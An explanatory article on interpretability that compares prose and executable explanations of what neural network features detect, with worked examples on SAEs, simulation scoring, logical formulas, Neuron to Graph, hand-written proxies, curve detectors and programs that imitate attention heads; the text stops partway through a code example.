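# Programs versus prose as explanations of what a neural network feature detects

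## What does it mean to explain what a feature detects?

A neural network turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output using many small arithmetic units called neurons. In a language model, each neuron computes a number, called its activation, for every token (a word or piece of a word). The neuron "fires" when its activation is above zero. If a neuron fires on French text and little else, a researcher may label it a French detector. Finding such detectors and stating what they detect is part of interpretability, the field that studies the inside of trained networks.

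Single neurons often make poor detectors. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (messages a web browser sends) and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. A common hypothesis is that a network represents more properties than it has neurons, and that each property has its own direction, which is a weighted combination of neurons.

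The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for recovering those directions. It is a small second network that researchers train to take in the activity x of one part of the language model and to reproduce it. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, use the form

c = ReLU(Mx + b),  x̂ = Mᵀc

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, each row of M is a direction, and b is an offset. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁. The first term penalises a poor copy. The second penalises total activity, so that only a few entries of c are above zero on any one token. Each entry of c is the activation of one SAE feature. There can be far more of these than neurons: Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 features.

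In the broad sense, a feature is a neuron or direction that yields one number per input and that a researcher treats as a detector. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish this number from a concept, which is a quality, expressed in words, that an input has or lacks. Training an SAE produces only the numbers. Matching them to concepts is a separate step, which produces labels such as "North Dakota or its communities" for a feature in an SAE trained on speeches in Congress.

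People want labels for features because they cannot act on an unnamed direction. Bricken and colleagues write that a good set of features would let people monitor a network for a given feature and change the network's behaviour predictably. Anthropic used SAE features to investigate the behaviour of its model Claude Opus 4.6 in the alignment assessment before release. In *AuditBench* (2026), a test of methods for finding hidden behaviours in language models, an AI auditor can request the features most active on 50 prompts, with their written explanations. A wrong label could mislead the auditor. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) therefore treats automatic feature names as hypotheses that still need tests on new examples and on the model's behaviour.

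### The explain-and-score pipeline

Researchers first labelled neurons by reading the text on which each one fired. That does not scale to hundreds of thousands of neurons, let alone to SAEs with millions of features. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, handed the work to a language model, and most later methods descend from theirs. Cunningham and colleagues set out their version of it in enough detail to follow:

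1. **Collect.** They run the model under study over 64-token fragments from 50,000 lines of web text, record the feature's activation on every token, and rescale the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. **Explain.** They take the 20 fragments with the highest activations and show five of them, with the numbers, to an explainer model (GPT-4), which writes a short description of when the feature fires.
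3. **Predict.** They give the description to an evaluator model (GPT-3.5), which predicts the activation on each token of ten other fragments. Five of these contain strong activations and five come from a random draw. Bills and colleagues call this step simulation.
4. **Score.** They compute the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations.

The result is the simulation score. With a for the actual activation on a token and p for the predicted one, and with bars for averages, it is the Pearson correlation

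r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(p − p̄)²]

where the sums run over all tokens in all the test fragments. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the feature, and 0 means no linear relation. Only the pattern counts: doubling every prediction leaves r unchanged. Among the first five features of one SAE, Cunningham and colleagues report 0.55 for "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'", 0.19 for "legal terms and court case references" and −0.11 for "actions performed by a subject or object". The last description predicted slightly worse than no description would.

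Bills and colleagues at OpenAI released explanations and scores for all 307,200 neurons of a GPT-2 model. Over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. Some of the low scores may be due to the neurons themselves, since a polysemantic neuron may have no short description.

The choice of test text also matters a good deal, because most features fire rarely and a small random sample may contain no strong activation. Mixing top fragments with random ones avoids the need for a large sample, but it can miss descriptions that are too broad. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open tools for this work, gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but the test will seldom expose it, because few of the random fragments contain "stop" in any other setting. The text shown to the explainer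 matters too. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, found that showing only the strongest examples gave concise descriptions that missed weaker firings, while sampling evenly across activation levels could give descriptions too broad to be useful. A feature's strong and weak firings can differ sharply. Bricken and colleagues studied a feature for Arabic script and found that 98% of its strongest firings were on Arabic script, compared with 25% of its faintest.

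Paulo and colleagues also replaced simulation with yes-or-no questions that take less compute. In detection, the evaluator model reads a description and a passage and judges whether the feature fires anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the evaluator judges whether they fit the description. Both methods are still used, with variations. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two language models each wrote one-sentence descriptions and tested the other's. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has the evaluator sort documents into bands of activation. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and true bands.

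A high score on such tests can have little to do with the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored fuzzing tests on Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their labels. The software that built the tests put more marks on passages where the feature did not fire (3.6 on average) than on passages where it did (1.9). Chen wrote a rule that only counts marks and is given the number that non-firing passages carry. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on firing and non-firing passages, was 0.969. Language models given the description reached 0.838. The descriptions were still useful on text without these cues, where one evaluator's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the feature when it was given the right description and 0.013 when it was given another feature's. But a score such as 0.84 is hard to interpret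 without knowing what a rule that ignores the description would score.

### Forms an explanation can take

The pipeline does not require the explanation to be English prose. The table gives six forms of explanation for an invented feature that fires on clock times followed by "p.m.", and lists what has to apply each one to a new input.

| Form | The "p.m." feature in that form | What applies it |
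|---|---|---|
| Free prose | Clock times followed by "p.m." | A person or an evaluator model |
| Structured pattern | `[:field clock time:][:symbol p.m.:]` | An evaluator model with a key to the notation |
| Logical formula | `clock_time AND before_pm` | A computer, once someone has labelled the text for both properties |
| Regular expression | `\d{1,2}(:\d\d)? p\.m\.` | A pattern matcher, character by character |
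| Python function | Code that finds "p.m." and checks whether the word before it is a number, in digits or letters | The Python interpreter |
| Logic program | `fires(T) :- clock_time(T), next(T,U), pm(U).` | A logic interpreter, with background facts that define the three conditions |

The structured pattern in the table uses semantic regexes, a notation that Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) designed in *Semantic Regexes* to sit between prose and code. The last line reads: T fires if T is a clock time, U comes right after T, and U is "p.m.".

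An explanation can be tested only once its denotation, the set of inputs it picks out, is settled. The rules of the programming language settle this for a regular expression, but for prose the reader has to decide. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, when they audited descriptions from the pipeline of Bills and colleagues. For example, they had to decide whether "years between 2000 and 2003" includes 2000 and 2003, and they chose to include both. They generally replaced each description with a finite list of strings before testing it. When a description concerned spelling, the language model that judged whether a string fit made mistakes, so they used a regular-expression program instead.

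Code and interpretation overlap more than the table suggests. Someone has to label the text before a logical formula can run, and that person may also be unsure about some cases. The Python programs in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) can call spaCy, a language-processing library whose grammatical labels come from trained models. A program that does so gives everyone the same answer only if they all run the same version of the library.

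### Precision and recall on ten sentences

A sentence counts as a firing if the feature's activation is above zero on at least one of its tokens. The prose explanation is "clock times followed by 'p.m.'". The executable one is a line of Python that returns true or false, i.e. a predicate:

```python
import re

def fires(text):
    return bool(re.search(r"\d{1,2}(:\d\d)? p\.m\.", text))
```

The pattern matches one or two digits, then optionally a colon and two more digits, then a space and the exact characters "p.m.". The feature is invented, and so are the sentences and firings below.

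| Sentence | Feature fires | Prose predicts | Python predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The train leaves at 5:40 p.m. | yes | yes | yes |
| Dinner is at 7 p.m. sharp. | yes | yes | yes |
| The bar shuts at 11:15 p.m. on Fridays. | yes | yes | yes |
| Doors open at seven p.m. | yes | yes | no |
| The call is at 4 PM. | yes | readers differ | no |
| The alarm rang at 6:30 a.m. | no | no | no |
| The p.m. shift is short of staff. | no | no | no |
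| Ward 7 p.m. staff have a new rota. | no | no | yes |
| The film ends at 21:30. | no | no | no |
| She ran 5 miles before lunch. | no | no | no |

Precision is the share of predicted firings that are real. The Python function predicts four firings and three are real, so its precision is 3/4, or 0.75. Recall is the share of real firings that the explanation predicts. The function predicts three of the five real firings, so its recall is 3/5, or 0.6. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.75 × 0.6 / (0.75 + 0.6) ≈ 0.67. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of sentences where the feature fires and the explanation predicts it will, divided by the number where at least one of these is true. Here that is 3/6, or 0.5.

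The prose description has no single score because readers can disagree about whether it covers "The call is at 4 PM." One reader takes the quotation marks in the description literally and rejects "PM" because it has capitals and no full stops. Another takes "p.m." to mean the abbreviation in any spelling and accepts it.

| Explanation | Precision | Recall | F1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose, literal reader | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
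| Prose, liberal reader | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Python function | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Prose does better here on either reading, but the comparison favors it because the feature was made up to fit the prose. The function's advantage is that anyone who runs it gets the same three errors: a number written as a word, a different spelling of "p.m.", and a ward number that happens to come before "p.m.". A programmer can fix the second by allowing capitals and optional full stops, which raises both precision and recall to 0.8. Fixing the other two requires something closer to understanding the sentence. Precision also depends on the mix of test sentences, and a hospital's staff notices would produce many more false matches than a novel.

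A test that reports only precision or only recall can reward a bad explanation. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with six images (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that fires on pets. The explanation "animal" has perfect recall, and "cat" has perfect precision, but of the explanations compared, only "pet" has a perfect intersection over union (IoU). This matters in practice because, according to *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), most evaluations check only whether an explanation fits the inputs with the highest activations, which amounts to measuring recall.

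These counts treat firing as all or nothing. Hayes and colleagues use a version of IoU for graded activity. It takes the smaller and the larger of the predicted and actual values at every position, then divides the sum of the smaller values by the sum of the larger ones. A program that finds the right places but predicts half the true strength would score 0.5.

### Intervention

All of these measures compare an explanation with the inputs on which a feature fires, but they don't show whether the rest of the network uses the feature. To find out, researchers intervene by changing an internal value while the network runs and observing the output. Cunningham and colleagues removed the activity of a feature that fires on apostrophes. This mainly made the model less likely to predict a following "s", as one would expect if the model uses the feature to complete words like "let's". Huang and colleagues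 describe swapping in a value from another input instead. While a model processes "The year after 2023 is", the researcher sets one neuron to the value it had on a sentence with a different year. If the neuron represents the year, the answer should change to match.

Intervention can also test an explanation as a whole. Bills and colleagues proposed overwriting a neuron's activations with the values the evaluator model predicts from the description, then measuring how far the network's output shifts. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) gives the score as one minus the ratio of that shift to the shift from overwriting the neuron with its average value. A description scores 1 if the overwriting leaves the output unchanged, and 0 if it shifts the output as much as using the average does. The procedure takes a lot of computation, so Bills and colleagues mostly relied on correlation,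 which they found to be a reasonable proxy.

Explaining a feature by the inputs that activate it has limits that better wording would not remove. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes a model produce words related to reputation, but the inputs that activate it follow no simple pattern. A feature can also have an obvious trigger but an unknown function. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might count sentences, and "fires on full stops" would be equally accurate in both cases.

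## How were the first executable explanations of neurons made?

The first executable explanations came about three years before the pipeline of Bills and colleagues. Researchers either found these early explanations by automated search or wrote them by hand, one feature at a time. Stating the explanations and applying them to an input required no language model.

### Logical formulas over labelled concepts

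Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas introduced the automatic search in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020). They built on Network Dissection, a method for image models that uses pictures whose pixels people have labelled with concepts such as water or blue. It gives each neuron the one label whose pixels best match the places where the neuron is active. Many neurons match no single label well, so Mu and Andreas allowed formulas that join labels with AND, OR and NOT. One neuron received the formula `(water OR river) AND NOT blue`.

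Their image model was ResNet-18, trained to recognise scenes such as kitchens and streets, and they explained the 512 neurons of its final hidden layer. For each neuron the procedure runs as follows:

1. **Binarise.** Run the network over the labelled pictures and stretch the neuron's coarse grid of activations to the size of each picture. Choose a threshold that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. Above it the neuron counts as on, and below it as off.
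2. **Score single labels.** Compute the IoU between the pixels where the neuron is on and the pixels that carry each label. Keep the ten best labels.
3. **Extend.** Join each of the ten with every label in the collection, using AND, OR and AND NOT. Score the results and keep the ten best formulas.
4. **Repeat** until the formulas reach a maximum length, then return the best one.

This is a beam search, and the ten formulas it keeps at each step are the beam. The collection has about 1,100 labels, so there are about 12 billion ways to join three of them. The beam search tests only about 33,000 formulas at each step. It can miss the best formula, because it never tests a combination whose first half did not make the top ten.

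A worked example shows how a formula gains on a single label. The pixel counts below are invented.

| Pixels | Number | Neuron on |
|---|---|---|
| Water, not blue | 100 | 60 |
| Water, blue | 80 | 5 |
| River, not blue | 40 | 25 |
| River, blue | 10 | 0 |
| Neither water nor river | many | 30 |

The neuron is on at 120 pixels in all. The label `water` covers 180 pixels and catches 65 of the 120, so its IoU is 65 / (180 + 120 − 65) ≈ 0.28. Adding `river` raises the catch to 90 but also the area covered, to 230, which gives 90 / 260 ≈ 0.35. Removing the blue pixels costs only 5 hits and cuts the area to 140:

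IoU = 85 / (140 + 120 − 85) = 85 / 175 ≈ 0.49

Real scores were much lower, with an average IoU of 0.059 for a single label per neuron and 0.099 for formulas of up to ten labels. Allowing more than ten labels added little. Longer formulas can't lower the score, since the search can always fall back on a shorter one, but an increase of two thirds is substantial. Even so, the average formula and its neuron overlapped on only about a tenth of the area covered by at least one of them.

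The longer formulas corrected some labels. Network Dissection had labeled one neuron a bullring detector, but the formula showed that it responds to sports fields in general. Mu and Andreas read the formulas of 128 randomly chosen neurons and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while the other 31% fired on at least some unrelated things. Some formulas in the meaningful group made sense only after a look at the pictures. For example, `cradle OR autobus OR fire escape` seems arbitrary, but all three objects have vertical rails, which the collection has no label for.

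Mu and Andreas also applied the method to a language model trained on natural language inference, the task of predicting whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it, or does neither. Each pair of sentences counts as one position, as a pixel does in an image. The concepts are the presence of common words in the premise or the hypothesis, parts of speech, and the share of words the two sentences have in common. The formulas exposed shortcuts. One neuron fired when the hypothesis contained "nobody" and pushed the model towards "contradiction". Another fired when the two sentences shared most of their words and pushed it towards "follows". Such cues work on the training data because the people who wrote its sentences had habits, such as writing "nobody" when asked for a contradiction.

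The better a formula fitted a neuron, the more accurate the image model was when that neuron was active, and the less accurate the inference model was. A neuron that is easy to explain may be detecting a sensible concept or a crude shortcut, and IoU does not distinguish between the two.

Mu and Andreas tested the formulas most directly by using them to fool the models. Given the premise "Three women prepare a meal in a kitchen" and the hypothesis "The ladies are cooking", the inference model correctly predicted that the hypothesis follows. When they changed the hypothesis to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the model predicted "contradiction", although the new sentence does not contradict the premise. They also edited pictures. The neuron for water that is not blue contributes strongly to the class "swimming hole", and recolouring the water changed the prediction to a different class.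 These edits test more than the IoU does, because they check whether a formula can predict how the model's output will change on a new input. However, they are a few chosen cases and do not give a success rate across neurons.

Andreas later worked on explanations that a language model writes in Python. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) reversed the search in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. They start from a human concept and look for a group of SAE features that all fire on it, so AND joins features instead of labels. In their illustration, three features fire on tigers, and one of them also fires on cars. That feature is a poor tiger detector by itself, but requiring the other two to fire as well can screen out the cars.

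### Neuron to Graph

The formulas require data that people have already labelled. *Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) avoided this step for language models by using the model's own tokens as the vocabulary. Its program takes the texts that activate a neuron most strongly and compiles them into a structure that lists which tokens activate the neuron and which earlier tokens must be present.

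In an invented example, a neuron's activation reaches 8.0 on the word "except" in "It rained all week and everyone here except Tom went home". For simplicity, each word is one token.

**Pruning** finds the shortest stretch of text that keeps at least half of the neuron's original activation. The program starts with the token that has the highest activation and adds earlier tokens one at a time until it reaches that threshold. Suppose the original activation is 8.0, and "except" alone gives 0.9, "here except" gives 1.1 and "everyone here except" gives 6.0. The program stops at "everyone here except". Words after "except" do not affect its activation because this kind of model processes text from left to right.

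**Token importance** separates the words that matter from those that merely stand in between. The program replaces each remaining token in turn with a meaningless padding token and computes

importance = 1 − (activation with the token replaced) / (original activation)

If replacing "everyone" drops the activation from 6.0 to 1.2, the importance of "everyone" is 1 − 1.2/6.0 = 0.8. If replacing "here" drops it only to 5.7, the importance of "here" is 0.05. An earlier paper on the method, *N2G* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), gives 0.75 as a threshold that worked well, so "everyone" stays and "here" becomes a wildcard.

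**Substitution** searches for similar inputs missing from the example texts. DistilBERT, a small language model that fills in blanks, suggests replacements for each important token. The program runs each new text through the model under study and keeps those that produce at least half the activation of the pruned text. Here it would keep "everybody" (activation 5.2) and "nobody" (4.4) but not "she" (0.8).

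**Building the trie** puts the surviving texts into one structure. A trie is a tree in which sequences that begin the same way share a branch. In this one the sequences run backwards, from the token that fires to the context before it. The program divides each activation by the highest value the neuron reaches anywhere in the training data, here 8.0, and stores the result at the end of the branch:

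```
except
└── (any token)
    ├── everyone    0.75
    ├── everybody   0.65
    └── nobody      0.55
```

To predict the activation on a new token, the program looks for the token at the top of the trie and then reads the text backwards. In "everybody else except", it matches "except", then matches "else" to the wildcard, then matches "everybody" and returns 0.65. It returns the highest value if several branches match and 0 if none do. It would return 0 for "everyone except", because the wildcard requires exactly one token between the two words. The trie covers that phrase only if one of the example texts contained it.

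For display, the program removes the wildcards and merges repeated tokens, which turns the trie into the graph that gives the method its name.

#### The test on a six-layer model

Foote and colleagues built a graph for every neuron in a six-layer language model with 3,072 neurons per layer. This took about 48 hours on a single graphics processor, or roughly nine seconds per neuron. The model's activation function (SoLU) makes it less likely that many neurons fire at once, which tends to produce neurons that are easier to interpret than those in an ordinary model. The method therefore probably works better on this model than it would on an ordinary one.

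For each neuron, the researchers took the 20 texts with the highest activations from a public collection, built the graph from ten and tested it on the other ten. They counted the neuron as firing on a token if its activation there was above half of its maximum. They scored the tokens where it fired separately, because a neuron is inactive on almost every token, so a program that always predicted no firing would get a nearly perfect overall score.

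Two simple baselines used the same ten texts. The token lookup stores the highest activation seen for each token and ignores the context. The n-gram lookup also stores the five preceding tokens and predicts a firing only if all of them match. The table gives the averages for the first and last layers.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron to Graph | 0.67 → 0.38 | 0.84 → 0.68 | 0.68 → 0.37 |
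| Token lookup | 0.45 → 0.20 | 0.89 → 0.81 | 0.53 → 0.27 |
| N-gram lookup | 0.97 → 0.86 | 0.13 → 0.26 | 0.17 → 0.28 |

(The F1 values are lower than the precision and recall beside them would imply, because Foote and colleagues computed F1 for each neuron before averaging.)

The graphs beat both baselines on F1 in every layer. They keep most of the token lookup's recall but make far fewer false predictions because they require some context. The n-gram lookup is almost always right when it predicts a firing, but it misses most firings because few five-word contexts recur exactly. Its high precision also shows that the graphs still leave out context that the neuron depends on.

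The lead over the token lookup shrinks with depth, from as much as 0.21 in the second layer to 0.10 in the last two. Neurons in the first layers tend to respond to a few particular tokens in narrow settings. Foote and colleagues attribute the decline to deeper neurons often responding to a subject that many different words can express, such as software licences, when ten texts contain only some of those words. Deeper neurons also depend on more context. One neuron in the fifth layer responds to text that begins "category: reptiles", and its activation jumps at each "idae", as in "Gekkonidae", a family of geckos.

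The n-gram lookup's recall fits this account less well, since it rises in the last layer from 0.16 to 0.26. Foote and colleagues suggest that this is because deeper neurons require longer and more specific contexts. Verbatim repetition in the texts, such as stock phrases that appear in both halves of the sample, would also raise recall, and the test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

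All of these scores were measured on the texts that activate each neuron most. They don't cover weaker activations or ordinary text, where a graph has many more chances to fire wrongly.

#### Searching and comparing neurons

Foote and colleagues wanted to search the graphs as well as score them. A program can search graphs for exact tokens, whereas finding every neuron related to a topic from prose descriptions requires a search by meaning, because two descriptions can say the same thing in different words. One token search found neurons related to import statements in programming languages, including two in the third layer that respond to basic syntax in Go and Python, and one in the fifth that responds to the names of popular Python packages.

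Another search looked for graphs in which the same token appears as both a trigger and context. It found a neuron that fires on unrelated tokens when they are part of a repeating sequence, such as "a b … a b". This matters because language models use repetition to predict what comes next. The search would have been difficult with the raw example texts, which contain so many irrelevant words that almost any token would match.

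Graphs can also show that a neuron is polysemantic. One neuron's graph has three unconnected pieces: a Dutch phrase, a Swedish phrase, and variations on the English "a fun, over the top". A single-sentence description would have to list all three or leave some out.

Finally, Foote and colleagues compared every neuron with every other, about 170 million pairs. Sixty pairs shared more than 90% of their trigger tokens and more than 90% of their context tokens. In one pair the graphs were identical, although one neuron is in the second layer and the other in the fifth. The model may spread one property over several neurons, or it may have spare copies because training sometimes switches neurons off at random (dropout). If someone switches off one neuron to remove an unwanted behaviour, its duplicate might still produce it. But each graph summarises only ten texts, so a match justifies testing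 two neurons together but doesn't prove that they do the same thing. Other researchers later used Neuron to Graph to score sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

### Hand-written proxies for SAE features

Bricken and colleagues used executable explanations for the narrower purpose of showing that certain SAE features fire on one kind of text and little else. Reading examples would not show this for a feature that may fire on tens of thousands of tokens, so they wrote a formula, which they call a proxy, for each kind of text and compared it with the feature.

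A proxy scores how much more likely a string s is if it comes from the hypothesised context than if it comes from the training data as a whole:

score(s) = log [ P(s | context) / P(s) ]

Bricken and colleagues calculate P(s) by multiplying the overall frequencies of the tokens in s. They calculate P(s | context) from a simple model of the context. They treat DNA as a random string of the letters A, T, C and G, each with probability 1/4. They treat base64, a way of writing binary data as text, as a random string of 64 permitted characters, each with probability 1/64, and give any other character a probability of 10⁻¹⁰. Since earlier text can affect a feature, they give each token the highest score among the strings that end with that token.

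Suppose that "GATTACA" consists of two tokens, each with a frequency of one in a million. Then P(s) is 10⁻¹² and P(s | DNA) is (1/4)⁷, or about 6.1 × 10⁻⁵. The ratio is about 61 million and the score, its natural logarithm, is 17.9, so the proxy classes the string as DNA. The string "TGG AGT" is also seven characters long. With the same token frequencies and a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ for the space, P(s | DNA) is about 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ and the score is −3.7, so the proxy rejects a genuine DNA sequence because of one space.

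For Arabic script the formula simplifies. By Bayes' rule, P(s | Arabic) / P(s) equals P(Arabic | s) / P(Arabic). Bricken and colleagues set P(Arabic | s) to 1 if every character of s belongs to the ranges that Unicode, the standard numbering of characters, reserves for Arabic script, and to 10⁻¹⁰ if any does not. About 0.13% of the training tokens are Arabic, so a purely Arabic string scores about log(1/0.0013) ≈ 6.6 whatever it means. The proxy is in effect a check on character codes. (Some tokens are only part of a character. For those, the researchers sampled occurrences and counted how often the token belonged to Arabic text.)

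They then checked each proxy against the activations of the matching feature. For Arabic they did this over 40 million tokens.

| Feature | Correlation with its proxy | Where the two disagree |
|---|---|---|
| DNA | 0.80 | The proxy rejects sequences that contain spaces or punctuation |
| Arabic script | 0.74 | The feature is silent on some Arabic tokens, such as the prefix "al-", where another feature fires |
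| Hebrew script | 0.55 | Another feature covers tokens that hold the first part of a character |
| Base64 | 0.38 | The proxy accepts hexadecimal strings, which have a feature of their own |

A low correlation between a feature and its proxy can come from errors in either one. When Bricken and colleagues looked at random cases in which the DNA feature and its proxy disagreed, the feature was right in all but two. It even fired on the characters "5'-", which are not DNA but conventionally come just before it. They also attributed the low correlation for base64 to its proxy, which they considered too broad. They had to read the text to reach these conclusions, because the correlation alone would have made the base64 feature look like a poor detector.

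Bricken and colleagues then set the Arabic feature to zero, which made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. They also trained a second model from a different random starting point and found a feature in it whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the Arabic feature. These two features match each other more closely than either the Arabic or the DNA feature matches its formula.

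The proxies gave unusually firm evidence about four of the 4,096 features. Bricken and colleagues say they picked these four because they were easy to analyse. They expected most features to respond to contexts that are hard to define with a simple proxy, such as text about fantasy games. For the wider set they went back to prose explanations. A human rater scored a sample, and they ran the explain-and-score pipeline with Claude.

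### Hand-set curve detectors

A proxy can predict a feature well but compute its prediction in an entirely different way from the model. The Arabic proxy, for example, looks up character codes, which the language model never receives as input. A stricter stand-in would reproduce the computation as well as the result. Researchers then mostly at OpenAI attempted this for an image model.

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, an image classifier. One of its early layers contains neurons that respond to curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each neuron responds most strongly to a different orientation, and together they cover the full circle. Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. Some are familiar from neuroscience, such as showing that when a picture is rotated, one neuron stops firing as the neuron for the next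 orientation starts. The last and most demanding argument is that researchers who understand how the neurons work should be able to make curve detectors by hand-setting all the weights, the numbers that fix how strongly one neuron excites or inhibits another.

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) made a network by hand that covers hundreds of neurons over five layers. A small Python program fills in its weights. According to Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, the network has about 50,000 weights, and one of the researchers chose them without looking at the original network's weights.

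The design follows how the researchers think InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors. The first layer contains edge filters, each responding to a boundary at one angle. The next layers combine edge filters into line detectors, and then line detectors into simple-curve detectors. A full curve detector receives positive weights from the line and simple-curve detectors at each point along its curve whose orientation matches the curve's direction there. Short strokes that follow an arc therefore excite it, while a straight line matches at only a few points. Because the detectors in a family are rotated copies of one another, a designer only has to work out one. Shah estimates that this symmetry cuts the amount to be understood by a factor of about 50.

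Cammarata and colleagues compared the hand-set neurons with the natural ones on synthetic images of curves. Curves suit this test because artificial ones are easy to generate, as the companion article *Curve Detectors* notes, and a researcher can vary radius and orientation separately to cover the whole range. The hand-set neurons responded approximately as the natural ones did across that range.

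The hand-made neurons did not match the natural ones in every respect. Shah notes that the hand-made version does not handle colours and textures the way the original does. Plain synthetic curves would not reveal this difference, so the match on them supports the account of how the network detects the shape but leaves open how it handles real photographs. The natural neurons also respond slightly more when the two sides of a curve differ in colour. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that they do not understand the role of many smaller weights, and they do not rule out that something other than a curve occasionally activates the neurons.

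The hand-set network is stronger evidence for the researchers' theory than a good prediction score would be, because they used the theory to set every weight, and the theory could easily have failed to produce a working detector. But building the network took years of studying one family of neurons, in a model that is tiny compared with language models.

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) later applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers and found further curve detectors that do not correspond to single neurons. The paper also shows why small differences matter when comparing a network with a substitute. A popular software port of InceptionV1 differed slightly from the original in one normalisation step, which significantly changed the model's behaviour.

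### The limits of a fixed vocabulary

All of these explanations use a vocabulary that someone fixed in advance. A computer can apply them only because every term already has a definition. The formulas use the labels that people had attached to the pictures or sentences, and Neuron to Graph uses the model's tokens and a wildcard. The proxies use sets of characters, and the hand-set curve detectors use edges and lines.

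An executable explanation can fail even when the neuron is simple. The vertical-rail neuron was explained by a list of three objects because nobody had labelled rails. That list covers the rails on a fire escape but misses those on a balcony. The rule for the repeating-sequence neuron fits in one sentence, but its graph is a long list of particular tokens because a trie cannot express "the same token as before". Foote and colleagues saw the rule in the list. In both cases, a person described in prose what the executable form could not express.

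The vocabulary also affects which neurons look polysemantic. Zhang and colleagues define a concept as a set of inputs. By that definition, the inputs that activate a neuron always form one concept, and the neuron looks polysemantic only if human vocabulary has no single word for that set. If the researchers had not noticed the rails, `cradle OR autobus OR fire escape` would have looked like a mixture of unrelated things. Some of the 31% of neurons that Mu and Andreas judged to be mixtures may be similar cases, though others surely respond to several unrelated things.

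A larger vocabulary would help, but people would have to apply each new label to the data. Foote and colleagues suggest instead comparing tokens by their embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent them, so that one branch of the trie could match any word close in meaning to "everyone". The graph could then match words that its example texts never contained, but its predictions would depend on a second trained model to determine which words are close.

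## Can a language model write a program that stands in for part of a network?

A language model that writes Python can combine words, positions and grammar in whatever way the examples suggest, without depending on a fixed list of labels. In June 2026 Hayes and colleagues tested how well such programs imitate parts of a trained network. They had a language model write programs for parts of four other language models, then ran three of those models with the programs in place.

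The parts were attention heads. For each token in a text, an attention head divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens it can draw on, usually the token itself and the ones before it. It then mixes information from those tokens in proportion to their weights and passes the result to the current position.

An attention head therefore routes information. It is not a feature detector, because it does not produce a single number that shows whether the input has some property. The results of Hayes and colleagues apply to features only by analogy.

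### From attention maps to Python

On a text of n tokens, a head's weights form an n × n table called an attention map. Each row belongs to one token and shows where that token draws its information from. The model computes the map as

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

where Q and K each hold one vector of length d per token, computed from the model's internal activity. Softmax turns each row into positive weights that add up to 1. The program has to produce the same table from the text alone, without Q or K. Hayes and colleagues obtain it in six steps:

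1. **Record.** They run the model over TinyStories, a collection of short stories in simple English, and save each head's attention maps.
2. **Summarise.** They keep the largest 2.5% of the weights and write them out as pairs of tokens. For one head in GPT-2's first layer, the list shows "smile" giving 0.993 of its attention to itself.
3. **Prompt for code.** An explainer model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, receives a prompt of about 4,000 tokens and writes a Python function that takes a sentence and returns a map. The function can call libraries such as spaCy.
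4. **Score.** They compare the predicted maps with the real ones. A function that does not run scores zero.
5. **Refine once.** They show the explainer the sentences on which its program did best and worst, with the real and predicted patterns, and ask for a revision. They keep whichever version fits better on held-out stories.
6. **Choose from the library.** They pool the programs, try them on every head, and give each head the one that fits it best.

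The score is the graded version of IoU:

IoU(A, Â) = Σ min(Aᵢⱼ, Âᵢⱼ) / Σ max(Aᵢⱼ, Âᵢⱼ)

Here A is the real map, Â is the predicted one, and the sums run over every cell. Consider an invented head that sends most of its attention to the first token of a three-word sentence:

| Row for | Weight on "The" | Weight on "dog" | Weight on "slept" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 1.0 | – | – |
| "dog" | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
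| "slept" | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

A very simple program could send all the attention to the first token:

```python
def predict_attention_map(sentence):
    tokens = gpt2_tokenize(sentence)
    attention = np.zeros((len(tokens), len(tokens)))
    attention[:, 0] = 1.0
    return tokens, attention
```

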